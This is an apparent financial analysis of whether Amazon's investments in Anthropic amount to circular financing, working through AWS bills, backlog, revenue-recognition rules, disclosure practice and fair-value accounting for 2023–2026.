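The example below uses Anthropic's averages for the first half of 2026. The fee is $35, and running the model for customers costs $15. Anthropic's total compute bill was about $55 per $100 of revenue, so the other $40 went on compute for other purposes, mainly research and training. This fits the prospectus figures in Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, where less than a third of the compute bill went on serving customers. The table shows the extreme case in which Anthropic does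 all its research at AWS, although in practice it uses several suppliers.

| Step | Who gets the cash | Anthropic records | Amazon records, if net | Amazon records, if gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AWS customer pays for Claude | Amazon, $100 | $100 revenue | $35 revenue | $100 revenue |
| Amazon keeps its fee and passes on the rest | Anthropic, $65 | $35 selling expense | Nothing more | $65 cost |
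| Anthropic pays AWS to run the model | Amazon, $15 | $15 compute expense | $15 revenue | $15 revenue |
| Anthropic pays AWS for research and training | Amazon, $40 | $40 compute expense | $40 revenue | $40 revenue |
| End result | Amazon has $90, Anthropic $10 | $100 revenue, $10 left | $90 revenue | $155 revenue, $65 cost |

Amazon ends up with $90 of the customer's $100, from which it must pay for its data centres, and Anthropic has $10 left for salaries and everything else. If Anthropic did all its research elsewhere, Amazon would have $50. Amazon's actual share is somewhere between $50 and $90.

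The $100 came from a customer, not from Amazon's investment, so none of this is circular financing. Amazon's AI revenue can therefore depend heavily on Anthropic while other businesses supply the cash. The exception is Amazon's own use of Claude, for example by its programmers, because Amazon pays for that use and may get most of the money back.

Estimating demand for AI by adding up the revenue of AI labs and cloud companies counts many of the same dollars twice. In this example, one customer spent $100, but the two companies together report $190 of revenue, or $255 if Amazon records the sale gross. The same thing happens when a miller sells flour to a baker, and it isn't considered fraud.

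## How much of the spending Amazon's own money could cover

Amazon's investments were probably large enough to cover every AWS bill Anthropic received up to the middle of 2026. If Amazon invests all $25 billion it promised in April, its money could cover at most 23 percent of the minimum spending in the contract that began in May. Both estimates are upper limits because Anthropic also had money from other sources, and Amazon supplied only about 4 percent of the money Anthropic had in 2026.

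### The ten-year contract

In April, Amazon promised $25 billion and Anthropic promised to spend $110.0 billion at AWS, so by the simplest calculation Amazon's money would cover 22.7 percent of the spending. Adding the $8 billion of earlier notes raises the share to 30 percent. The 30 percent figure is hard to defend, because Amazon had paid the last of the $8 billion by the end of 2025 and Anthropic had other AWS bills to pay before the new contract began. The $110 billion is also a minimum. If Anthropic ended up spending $200 billion at AWS, $25 billion would cover 12.5 percent.

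But the timing of the money supports the critics more than the ten-year average does. Amazon's facility lapses around May 2029, so all of its $25 billion would arrive by the end of the contract's third year, with no new money after that. If Anthropic paid the minimum in equal yearly amounts, it would owe $33 billion by then, and Amazon's money could cover 76 percent of it. Sean notes that the cash moves only as Amazon delivers capacity, so payments will probably start lower, and the share covered in the early years could reach 100 percent.

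This assumes that Anthropic draws the whole facility. If it draws nothing more, Amazon's contribution stays at the $10 billion it paid in 2026, or 9 percent of the minimum.

### The bills up to June 2026

The best figures on Anthropic's AWS spending in the early years come from Zitron, one of the deal's harshest critics. In *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, he published monthly bills from an unnamed source, which he describes as cash paid after discounts and credits. They total $1.36 billion for 2024 and $2.67 billion for January to September 2025, or $4.0 billion over 21 months.

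Spending for 2023 and the last three months of 2025 has to be estimated. Anthropic paid AWS $53 million in January 2024. Twelve months at that rate would put 2023 at $0.6 billion, which is probably too high because the company was younger and smaller then. Three more months at September 2025's $519 million would add $1.6 billion. That would bring the total for 2023 to 2025 to about $6.2 billion, less than the $8.0 billion Anthropic received from Amazon. The September bill was 35 percent higher than August's, but even if the bills had kept rising that fast through December, the total would have been only $7.6 billion.

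Anthropic's total computing costs give a rough way to extend this into 2026. Using the prospectus figures in Parekh:

1. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue. On revenue of $376 million, that is $0.94 billion.
2. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents per dollar on revenue of $11.6 billion, or $5.6 billion. That was four times the figure for the same quarter of 2025, which must therefore have been about $1.4 billion.
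3. Compute for the first half of 2025 comes to about $2.3 billion. Zitron's AWS bills for those months total $1.44 billion, or 62 percent of it.
4. In the first half of 2026, compute cost $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If AWS still received 62 percent, it got about $5.5 billion.

Anthropic has added suppliers since 2025, so the true share may well be lower. That wouldn't change the conclusion, because the $10 billion Amazon invested in that half-year was more than Anthropic's computing costs from all suppliers combined.

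| | 2023 to 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon paid Anthropic | $8.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Anthropic paid AWS | About $6.2 billion | About $5.5 billion, at most $8.9 billion |
| Amazon's money ÷ AWS bills | About 129% | About 182%, at least 112% |
| Amazon's money ÷ all money Anthropic took in | About 23% | About 8% |

On these figures, Amazon had paid Anthropic $18 billion by June 2026 and received roughly $12 billion back. These totals are the best evidence for the claim that Amazon funds its own sales, stronger than the 23 percent figure that most arguments start from.

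One large payment could change the result for the early years. The Information, as Zitron quotes it, reported that Anthropic used up $5.6 billion of cash in 2024, more than half of it on a one-off payment for access to data centres. If that payment went to Amazon and is missing from the monthly bills, Anthropic paid AWS at least $9.0 billion by the end of 2025, and Amazon's $8.0 billion could have covered at most 89 percent of that.

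Anthropic probably needed Amazon's money in 2024. Its AWS bill that year was three and a half times its revenue of $386 million, so investors had to pay most of it. According to Zitron's list, investors other than Amazon put in about $2.1 billion that year. Even if Google also paid the full $2 billion it had promised in late 2023, Anthropic still had to cover $1.5 billion of its cash burn with Amazon's money or savings.

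### Anthropic's other money

In 2026 Amazon's money became a small part of a very large total:

| Source of cash in 2026 | Amount | Amazon's part |
|---|---|---|
| February funding round | $30 billion | None |
| Spring share sales to Google and Amazon | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| May funding round | $65 billion | $5 billion |
| Revenue, January to September | $33.3 billion | Amazon's own purchases of Claude, amount unknown |
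| Stock market listing | $91.6 billion | None known |
| Private placement beside the listing | $26.0 billion | None |
| Total | $260.9 billion | $10 billion, or 3.8% |

The $65 billion that Anthropic (2026) announced in May already includes Amazon's $5 billion and $10 billion from other cloud companies, so adding those investments separately would count them twice. With each investment counted once, the private rounds total $110 billion, close to the $110.8 billion of financing that Anthropic reported for the first half.

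The listing raised $93.5 billion, including extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. The $81.3 billion that newspapers reported on the first day left out those shares. Of the total, existing shareholders received about $2 billion and Anthropic received the remaining $91.6 billion (Anthropic 2026). The private placement was a separate sale of nonvoting shares to chipmakers and to cloud companies other than Amazon.

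Customers have contributed more than any investor to Anthropic's ability to pay for compute. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025, but 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. According to Zinner, the company says this is because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to buy. Revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded compute spending by $7.3 billion. Operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, so Anthropic could pay AWS and cover all its other running costs without using investors' money.

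That weakens the argument Zitron made in May that Anthropic cannot pay its cloud bills without constant new money from investors or the cloud companies. His claim was true in 2024, when revenue covered less than a third of the AWS bill, but it was out of date by the time he wrote it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has spent very little of what it has raised. At the end of June, it had $131.7 billion in hand out of $141.1 billion raised since it was founded. It had used up a net $9.4 billion, about half of what Amazon alone had put in.

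Critics reply that those six months were unusually good. Zitron (2026), in *Exit Liquidity*, argues that the Anthropic in the prospectus is a different company from the one that now owes hundreds of billions for compute, and he quotes the economist Paul Kedrosky, who said the filing was "as good as it looks" for the business in its current form. The third-quarter operating loss and the size of the bills due over the following year support this view. Anthropic will probably have to pay some of those bills with investors' money, but most of that money won't be Amazon's. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in September, and the listing and the placement brought in another $117.6 billion. Amazon's total investment to date equals about 7 percent of the combined sum.

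### Why nobody can trace the dollars

Suppose a company has $100 in its bank account, $10 from Amazon and $90 from others, and pays AWS $10. Amazon's money could be said to have paid all of the bill, a tenth of it, or none of it. The account holds $90 in every case, and no auditor could determine which description is correct, because there is no fact about whose dollars paid the bill.

For the first half of 2026, the same three descriptions give very different answers. Amazon's $10 billion could have paid all of Anthropic's AWS bills. Anthropic could also have paid them without Amazon's money and still had more than $120 billion left at the end of June. If Anthropic paid each bill proportionally from all its incoming money, Amazon's share was about 8 percent. Critics and defenders can therefore cite different accurate figures without settling the debate.

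A contract can restrict how a company uses money, as Broadcom's notes do. But if Amazon's $10 could go only to AWS, the company would use it to pay AWS and have another $10 of its own free for salaries. The restriction would change the company's spending only if the company would otherwise have spent less than $10 at AWS.

### Would Anthropic have bought the compute anyway?

What Anthropic would have bought from Amazon without the investment matters more than the share of the bills the investment could cover. If Anthropic would have bought $110 billion anyway, the investment brought Amazon no extra sales. If it would have bought $70 billion, the investment brought in $40 billion of business. The coverage percentages don't measure this effect, because an investment of any size can win a whole contract or nothing.

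Amazon's 2023 investment probably determined where Anthropic bought cloud computing. Google had been Anthropic's cloud provider for nearly eight months when Amazon invested and became the "primary" one. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says Amazon understood early on that it needed an anchor customer, one big enough to establish its AI cloud business, and invested in 2023 for that reason. Without Amazon's money, Anthropic, a young company with $41 million of revenue, would have had less to spend and little reason to spend it on Amazon's unfamiliar chips.

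By April 2026, Anthropic would clearly have bought a great deal of compute from some supplier in any case. It said that demand was straining its infrastructure, which a company might say to justify a deal, but it also bought heavily from suppliers that do not appear to have invested in it. It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI. Zinner puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once all that capacity is running, more than three times the average monthly minimum at AWS. Cape Fear Advisors found another $11.6 billion committed to Akamai, a company best known for delivering web content.

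These purchases show that Anthropic buys compute without an investment attached, but not that it would have accepted Amazon's terms without one. The SpaceXAI contracts are much easier to leave, and perhaps Amazon's investment was part of the reason Anthropic committed for ten years. A long contract can also bring a lower price or earlier access to computing capacity. Since both companies keep their prices private, outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

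Anthropic's long experience with Trainium also made AWS an obvious place to expand, and Amazon's early money helped bring that about. If Amazon bought a customer, it probably did so with the first few billion dollars, and the $25 billion that caused the argument may have changed much less.

### Did Amazon's backing bring in the other investors?

The economist Dean Baker argues in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026) that a substantial portion of what Anthropic spends with Amazon and Alphabet comes from those two companies. He says they paid for Anthropic's computing power directly, with their own money, and indirectly, because their backing was "a tremendously important vote of confidence" that made others more willing to invest. He also says there is nothing wrong with investing in a promising customer.

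The direct part is reasonable if one counts both Amazon and Google. Amazon's $10 billion was 8 percent of what Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026. Google bought another $10 billion of shares in the spring. If Google also supplied the remaining $10 billion that cloud companies invested in the May round, the two together provided about 24 percent.

The indirect part is harder to test, because nobody can observe what investors would have done without Amazon. It is plausible for 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic had little revenue and backing from Amazon and Google must have reassured people. After Amazon's second pledge, Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 and $13 billion that September. But Zitron estimates that Anthropic's monthly revenue rose about sevenfold between January and September 2025, and that growth would have attracted investors even without Amazon.

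For 2026, the order of events counts against Baker's argument. Investors put in $30 billion in February, two months before the new Amazon deal. The April bidders had already offered more than twice the price Amazon paid, so they are unlikely to have learned from Amazon's purchase that the shares were worth that much. The cloud contract itself may have reassured the May investors, because it eased the compute shortage that was limiting Anthropic's growth. That would suggest they valued the supply of compute, which Amazon could have provided without investing in Anthropic.

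Even if Baker is right about what persuaded investors, their money isn't Amazon's. A pension fund that buys Anthropic shares because Amazon did is risking its own money. When Anthropic spends that money at AWS, Amazon receives cash that it didn't supply, so the spending isn't circular. Baker has identified a different danger, which is that the investors may all be relying on the same judgment and could change their minds together.

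### Amodei's defence and his warning

Dario Amodei defended such deals at the New York Times DealBook Summit on 3 December 2025, two weeks after Bloomberg Law published *Anthropic Investments Add to Fears About Circular AI Deals* (2025). According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he acknowledged that Anthropic had done some circular deals, though on a smaller scale than others, and saw nothing wrong with them in principle.

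Published accounts of his arithmetic differ. Sources reports that he put the cost of a gigawatt of data centre at roughly $10 billion "over five years". The passage that Alberto Romero quotes refers to a customer who doesn't have $50 billion. He most likely meant $10 billion a year for five years, or $50 billion in total. A total of $10 billion would be far too low, since Anthropic's long-term contracts in early 2026 came to about $119 billion per gigawatt, though some of them run for much longer than five years.

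On that reading, a $10 billion investment by the supplier covers the first year, and the customer has to find the other $40 billion over the next four years, or $10 billion a year. If the customer spends 55 percent of its revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, it needs about $18 billion of revenue a year. Amodei told the conference that Anthropic would end 2025 with annualised revenue of $8 billion to $10 billion and might reach $20 billion or $50 billion the next year. Anthropic couldn't have afforded the gigawatt when he spoke, but it could a year later, even with revenue of $20 billion.

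The supplier's share in this example is 20 percent, close to the 23 percent in Amazon's April deal. The expected revenue has come in so far. Anthropic took in $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and another quarter at the third quarter's pace would bring the year's total to about $50 billion.

The defence fits the earlier deals better than the April one. Amodei's hypothetical customer lacks $50 billion now but will have it later. Anthropic's June balance implies that it had at least about $17 billion at the end of 2025, and it raised another $30 billion in February. By April it had access to close to $50 billion, and other investors were offering more on better terms, so it didn't need Amazon's $5 billion to pay for its first year at AWS.

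Amodei warned about the scale of these deals. He said that a company can overextend itself if it keeps adding them until it has to say, "By 2027 or 2028 I need to make $200 billion a year". Data centres take a year or two to build, so a company has to order capacity before it knows what it will earn. He said Anthropic tried to buy only what it could afford in a case so bad that there was only about a 10 percent chance of a worse one. Its shortage of compute the following spring suggests that it had ordered cautiously.

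Anthropic has been much less cautious since. Bloomberg Law put OpenAI's commitments at $1.4 trillion in November 2025, and a year later Anthropic's had reached $895.4 billion. Anthropic has signed for up to 5 gigawatts with Amazon and 5 more with Google and Broadcom. At $10 billion a year per gigawatt, all ten would cost $100 billion a year. If Anthropic spends 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, it would need about $182 billion a year in revenue to support them. That is very close to the figure he gave as an example of overreaching, and it leaves out compute from SpaceXAI and Microsoft.

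He returned to the subject in February 2026, saying that AI with the abilities of "a country of geniuses" could be one or two years away, but that the trillions in revenue might take another one, two or possibly five years. Fortune (2026) reported his view that buying data centres too quickly could be "ruinous" if a company's estimates were even slightly off. Two months later, Anthropic signed the ten-year contract with Amazon.

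## What the commitment does to AWS revenue and backlog

AWS revenue includes Anthropic's money only when Amazon delivers the computing service. Neither Anthropic's signing of the commitment in April 2026 nor Amazon's investment in Anthropic counts as revenue. The signing did enlarge the AWS backlog, which reached $578 billion at the end of September. Anthropic's $110.0 billion minimum equals about 19 percent of that backlog, by Sean's calculation. The minimum averages $11.0 billion a year, about 6 percent of AWS's annualised sales of $184 billion.

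### From signature to revenue

Suppose a customer commits to spending $100 on computing over ten years. The supplier buys $20 of the customer's shares at a fair price. The customer pays $5 in advance, then uses $8 of computing in the first year and pays the other $3.

| What happens | Supplier's cash | Supplier's revenue | Backlog afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer signs | $0 | $0 | $100 |
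| Supplier buys the shares | −$20 | $0 | $100 |
| Customer pays in advance | +$5 | $0 | $100 |
| Customer uses $8 of computing and pays the rest | +$3 | +$8 | $92 |

An advance payment is a liability, called unearned revenue, until the supplier delivers. Amazon had $25.0 billion of unearned revenue at the end of 2025, mostly from AWS customers and Prime members.

AWS may have to meet performance requirements as well as provide computing capacity. Amazon disclosed that its amended contract with Anthropic includes obligations "related to the performance of AWS chips", but did not say what happens if the chips fall short. If Anthropic then paid a lower price or received a credit, AWS would earn less from the same capacity.

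If Anthropic used less capacity than it committed to buy, AWS could also earn revenue from the unused part through Anthropic's shortfall payments. US accounting rules generally let a supplier record the expected payment gradually, in step with the customer's actual use, if it's confident of being entitled to the money. Otherwise, it has to wait until the customer is very unlikely to use the remaining capacity.

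The rules also let a supplier treat an agreement as a revenue contract only if it judges that it will probably collect the money. Anthropic easily meets that condition today. If Anthropic's finances collapsed, Amazon would have to reassess, and could not keep recording revenue just because the contract entitled it to payment.

### Two customers in the backlog

The AWS backlog almost tripled in a year:

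| At the end of | AWS backlog | Large commitments added since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $200 billion | |
| March 2026 | $364 billion | OpenAI, $138 billion |
| June 2026 | $496 billion | Anthropic, at least $110 billion |
| September 2026 | $578 billion | OpenAI again, amount not disclosed |

The $200 billion figure comes from MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), and the June figure comes from Chen's *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027* (2026). OpenAI's $138 billion is the $38 billion it committed in November 2025 plus the $100 billion over eight years that it added early in 2026.

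Anthropic's contract could account for up to 83 percent of the $132 billion increase in AWS's backlog between March and June. The share is probably lower, because the April contract amended an older one whose remaining value may already have been included in the March backlog.

OpenAI and Anthropic together committed $248 billion, or 43 percent of the September backlog. That share is slightly below the half that Romero reported for the four largest cloud companies combined. It is a rough figure because both customers have already used some of what they committed to buy, which lowers their share, but Amazon (2026) also listed a further OpenAI agreement in its third-quarter results without giving its size.

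Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, nevertheless described the backlog as diversified on the October earnings call, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). He has a point about the part outside the $248 billion, unless the new OpenAI agreement is very large. That part is about $330 billion, 65 percent more than the entire backlog a year earlier. But the total is still highly concentrated, because two customers account for over 40 percent of it and both depend on the same market for AI models.

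Backlog also exaggerates how much AWS depends on them for its current sales. Amazon's figure covers only contracts with an original term of more than a year. A company that spends $1 billion a year without such a contract adds nothing to the backlog, while one that commits to the same spending for ten years adds $10 billion. Anthropic's share of the backlog is therefore about three times the share of AWS's annual sales that its average minimum spending per year would make up.

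Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40 percent on $184 billion is about $74 billion in one year. OpenAI would pay about $17 billion a year if it spread its $138 billion over eight years, and Anthropic's minimum averages $11 billion a year. Even if all of this were new spending, it would account for only 38 percent of that growth. The rest would have to come from other customers, or from the two labs spending well above their averages. OpenAI may well contribute heavily in those years, because its roughly 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity begins to arrive in 2027, according to Amazon's first-quarter results (Amazon, 2026).

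### How much of AWS's growth comes from Anthropic

AWS sales rose 39 percent, from $33.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Amazon, 2025) to $46.0 billion a year later. Anthropic probably supplied about a quarter of the $13.0 billion increase.

Amazon doesn't publish the amount Anthropic pays it. US rules require a company to disclose when a single customer accounts for 10 percent or more of its total revenue. Amazon's total includes its huge retail business, so the threshold for the third quarter would have been about $20 billion. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure from all its suppliers in those three months. Anthropic could therefore have accounted for a fifth of AWS's revenue and still been far below the threshold.

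*Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) compares AWS's results with brokers' forecasts but doesn't separate Anthropic's contribution. In May, Zitron put that contribution at $12 billion a year, or $3 billion a quarter, which is about 8 percent of AWS's $37.6 billion of sales in the first quarter of 2026.

According to the monthly bills that Zitron published, Anthropic spent about $1.2 billion on AWS in the third quarter of 2025. The bills also suggest that AWS received about 62 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of that year. For a newer estimate, the table applies that share to Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026. The top row uses the full amount and gives an upper limit, and the next excludes the $5 billion that Rijo reported Anthropic spent on short-term compute.

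| What AWS received in the third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's AWS bill | Part of AWS's growth from Anthropic | AWS growth without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Anthropic's compute spending | $9.9 billion | 66% | 14% |
| 62 percent of it | $6.1 billion | 38% | 26% |
| 62 percent of it, without short-term compute | $3.0 billion | 14% | 35% |

The ceiling is impossible in practice because Anthropic also pays Google, SpaceXAI and others. The $6.1 billion estimate is probably also too high. The same method puts Anthropic's AWS bill at about $3.5 billion in the second quarter, so the bill would have risen by $2.6 billion in three months. AWS's total sales rose by only $3.8 billion in that time, which would leave $1.2 billion of growth from all its other customers.

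On the other hand, $3.0 billion would mean that Anthropic's bill fell while Amazon was delivering new capacity. A bill of around $4.5 billion seems more plausible. Anthropic would then have accounted for a quarter of AWS's growth over the year, and AWS would have grown about 31 percent without Anthropic. This estimate is rough because it relies on a 62 percent share from 2025, before Anthropic added several suppliers.

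The table leaves out the fees AWS earns by selling Claude to other businesses. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic paid about $1.35 billion a quarter to all the companies that sell Claude for it. If AWS had received all of that, Anthropic's share of the growth would have been about 10 percentage points higher. But these fees come from what other businesses pay for Claude, not from Amazon's investment.

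AWS grew faster than expected after the new contract began in May. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were among those predicting growth of about 33 percent for the second quarter (Haranas, 2026, *Amazon's AWS Earnings Preview*), but AWS grew 36.8 percent. Anthropic may not account for the difference, because analysts had known about the contract for three months by then. The extra growth could equally have come from other customers or from Amazon installing machines sooner than analysts expected.

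### When an investment changes the supplier's revenue

A supplier that overpays for a customer's shares gives a hidden discount, and US accounting rules require it to subtract that discount from revenue. Under paragraphs 606-10-32-25 to 32-27 of the US revenue standard, Topic 606 of the Accounting Standards Codification, a payment to a customer reduces the supplier's revenue unless the supplier gets something distinct in return. If the supplier pays more than fair value for what it gets, the excess reduces revenue. If it can't reasonably estimate the fair value, the entire payment reduces revenue.

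A customer's shares can count as a distinct purchase. A supplier that pays $5 billion for shares worth $5 billion has made an investment, and the payment does not reduce its revenue from that customer.

If Anthropic issued shares to Amazon for less than they were worth in order to obtain computing capacity, the discount could be part of the price of that capacity and so add to AWS revenue. Under paragraphs 606-10-32-21 to 32-24, a customer can pay for a service partly in something other than cash, including its own shares. The supplier values the shares at the start of the contract and counts that value as revenue as it delivers the service.

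For Amazon's April shares, the effect on revenue depends on whether one accepts the $5 billion it paid, the $10.5 billion implied by other investors' offers, or some lower value:

| Fair value of the April shares | Effect on AWS revenue | Revenue from the minimum over ten years | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | Amazon overpaid by $1 billion, which reduces revenue | $109.0 billion | −$0.1 billion |
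| $5 billion | None | $110.0 billion | $0 |
| $10.5 billion | The $5.5 billion discount is part of the price and adds to revenue | $115.5 billion | +$0.55 billion |

None of these changes would matter much to AWS, which has annualised sales of $184 billion. Even if Amazon invested the full $25 billion and received worthless shares, the correction would average $2.5 billion a year. That is 1.4 percent of AWS's sales, but 23 percent of the revenue from Anthropic's minimum commitment.

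In its first-quarter report, Amazon described the share purchase, the amended cloud contract and the $20 billion facility one after another. It did not say whether it had treated any part of the share purchase as part of the price of computing. Its later figures give a strong hint that it had not:

1. At the end of March, Amazon recorded its Anthropic preferred stock at $32.0 billion.
2. It bought another $10 billion of shares in April and May, which brings the total to $42.0 billion at cost.
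3. It then raised the recorded value by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, a figure that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes from Amazon's filing. That makes $92.5 billion.
4. Cape Fear Advisors found the same $92.5 billion in Amazon's September accounts, after an adjustment of only $39 million in the third quarter.

The numbers are consistent with Amazon first recording the April shares at the $5 billion it paid. If it had recorded them at $10.5 billion and set aside the $5.5 billion difference as future AWS revenue, the second-quarter increase would have been about $45 billion. Amazon therefore seems to have reported the whole difference as an investment gain rather than as cloud revenue.

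This treatment may be correct. The February investors had paid about the same price, and Amazon's shares carried no vote and were hard to sell, so Amazon could reasonably have concluded that the shares were worth $5 billion when the contract began. Outsiders can't check this because Amazon has not published its valuation or the date it used.

The price of computing is a bigger unknown. A supplier that wanted to inflate its revenue could buy the customer's shares at a fair price and then overcharge the customer for computing. Only someone who could compare the contract's prices with market prices would notice. If anything, the cheap April shares suggest that Anthropic may have got a lower price for computing in exchange, which would make AWS's reported revenue slightly too low.

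The accounting question will come up again if Anthropic draws on the remaining $15 billion, but it should be easier to answer because Anthropic's common stock now has a public price. If Amazon pays more than that price without a good reason, the excess should be subtracted from AWS revenue, and anyone who knows the terms of the draw can calculate it.

### What investigators had to prove at Homestore

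Homestore, a US website for property listings, shows what round-tripping looks like when someone proves it. In September 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, charged three former Homestore executives with fraud. It alleged that the company had inflated its advertising revenue by $46 million in the first three quarters of 2001. The money went round like this:

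1. Homestore paid other companies for products and services.
2. Those companies used the money to buy advertising from two media companies.
3. The media companies bought advertising from Homestore.
4. Homestore recorded the money as revenue, although it was its own cash coming back.

The three executives agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges.

Buying from a company that also buys from you is legal, so investigators had to show more than reciprocal purchases. They had to trace particular payments through several companies and show that each purchase depended on the next, that the revenue had no real substance, and that the executives knew this and hid the connections from the auditors.

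The Amazon deal looks quite different. Amazon and Anthropic announced the investment and the spending commitment together, and the computing is real. An accusation of round-tripping would need other evidence, such as a secret agreement that excused Anthropic from paying or bills for computing that AWS never supplied.

### Eighteen ties, four named on both sides

Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with the documents that its partners filed with the SEC in 2026. They counted eighteen ties, treating Google's shareholding and Google's cloud contract, for example, as two. Both sides named the other in only four:

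| Who names the other company | Number of ties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, SpaceX |
| Only Anthropic | 8 | Nvidia |
| Only the partner | 4 | Akamai |
| Neither | 2 | CoreWeave |

Gaps in disclosure are less worrying than they sound, because a company usually has to describe a contract only if it matters to its own investors, and a contract can matter far more to one side than the other. Akamai disclosed its $11.6 billion agreement with Anthropic, which averages about 39 percent of Akamai's yearly revenue. Anthropic, which has far larger commitments elsewhere, left Akamai out of its prospectus. Google's much larger cloud contract with Anthropic comes to about 4 percent of Alphabet's revenue, and Alphabet refers to its partner only as "a private company".

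Amazon is the most open of the partners by this measure. Of the four companies in the top row, only Amazon names Anthropic in its latest regular report, even though Anthropic's minimum commitment averages just 1.5 percent of Amazon's revenue. Broadcom writes "our customer" in its quarterly report and SpaceX writes "Customer B", although both named Anthropic in other documents. Nscale had not yet filed a regular report.

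*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an earlier article by Cape Fear Advisors, pointed out that Amazon's filings mention the cloud deal only as an amended "commercial arrangement". The exact minimum commitment became public only with Anthropic's prospectus, and neither company has published what Anthropic actually pays AWS each year.

A US prospectus normally has a section on dealings with insiders, where an investor might expect to find that number. Under SEC rules, the section covers directors, executive officers, their close relatives, and anyone who holds more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, so Amazon isn't covered, however much its stake is worth. Google isn't covered either. Anthropic can therefore leave a $110 billion contract with one of its largest investors out of that section, though it would have to report a $150,000 contract with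 a director's sister.

Anthropic describes the Amazon contract elsewhere in the prospectus, but the rule affected how much detail Anthropic had to give. If Amazon had held 5 percent of the voting shares, Anthropic would have had to disclose the approximate value of its dealings with Amazon over roughly the past three years.

The accounting rules use a broader test than the SEC's. They can treat a company as a related party if it has significant influence over another's management or policies, even without voting rights. Anthropic and its auditors judge in private whether Amazon's commercial ties to Anthropic amount to significant influence.

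## What the stake does to both companies' profits and valuations

Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion on 30 September 2026, having paid $18 billion for it. Excluding $10 billion of new investment, the stake's recorded value rose by $168 billion in the first nine months of the year. Only about $63 billion of that rise reached Amazon's net income, because Amazon holds much of the stake as loans. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $104 billion in the same nine months, mostly because it has to record those loans as a growing debt. Anthropic's revenue grew about thirteenfold over the year before.

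### How a higher valuation becomes Amazon profit

A fair value gain is an increase in the recorded value of an investment that the owner hasn't sold. Whether Amazon reports such a gain as profit depends on which type of Anthropic security rose in value.

Amazon's preferred stock in Anthropic had no market price before the listing. Amazon valued it at the last observed price until a new one appeared, usually in a funding round. It then updated the recorded value and reported the change in "other income", which is part of net income.

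Amazon estimates the value of its convertible notes every quarter, using the prices of Anthropic's other securities, the likely timing of a listing and a discount because the notes are hard to sell. It records gains in shareholders' equity rather than net income. When some of the notes convert into preferred stock, Amazon moves the gain on that part into net income.

Amazon recorded gains by both routes in the first quarter of 2026. Of the $16.8 billion gain it reported, $12.3 billion came almost entirely from the higher price of its Anthropic preferred stock, and $4.5 billion came from converting notes with a principal of only about $0.3 billion. Most of the gain on the notes had built up in earlier periods, and the conversion added to Amazon's profit without making the company any richer.

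| Quarter | Anthropic gains in net income, before tax | Amazon's net income, after tax | Rise in the notes, outside net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | $9.5 billion | $21.2 billion | |
| First quarter 2026 | $16.8 billion | $30.3 billion | About $1.2 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | $50.5 billion | $62.6 billion | $55.7 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | $0.04 billion | $20.7 billion | $48.3 billion |

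Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income for the second quarter, "primarily from our investments in Anthropic". The $50.5 billion in the table is the part that came from raising the value of its preferred stock after Anthropic's May funding round. Amazon set aside $15.9 billion for tax in the first half, mainly on its Anthropic gains, or about 24 percent of those gains. Without the $50.5 billion, its second-quarter net income would have been roughly $24 billion, a third more than a year earlier. The reported figure more than tripled.

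Anthropic held no new funding round in the third quarter, so the value of Amazon's preferred stock hardly changed. The notes rose by $48.3 billion as the listing approached, but none of that gain reached net income. Amazon reported a small fall in profit even though its Anthropic stake had one of its best quarters. It attributed the fall mainly to comparison with the year-earlier quarter, which had included a $9.5 billion gain. Net income is therefore a poor guide to the investment's performance in both good and bad quarters.

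### Why Anthropic reports a loss when its value rises

Suppose a company borrows $10 and the lender may take ten shares instead of repayment. If the shares rise from $1 to $24 each, the value of what the company owes rises from $10 to $240, and it records a loss of $230. The company has paid out no cash, and its business has presumably improved.

Anthropic's notes work this way. The company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing notes and similar instruments. By the end of September, the revaluation charge had reached $94.3 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Rijo reported that Anthropic's operating result, which excludes the revaluation, was a $974 million profit in the second quarter, before the third-quarter loss. Mowshowitz is nearly right to attribute the whole first-half loss to the notes, but $8.3 billion of it had other causes.

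I would not call the charge meaningless, and neither should a shareholder.

It measures what Anthropic's other owners give up because Amazon can take shares at a small fraction of today's price, which would dilute their stakes. It doesn't reduce Anthropic's cash.

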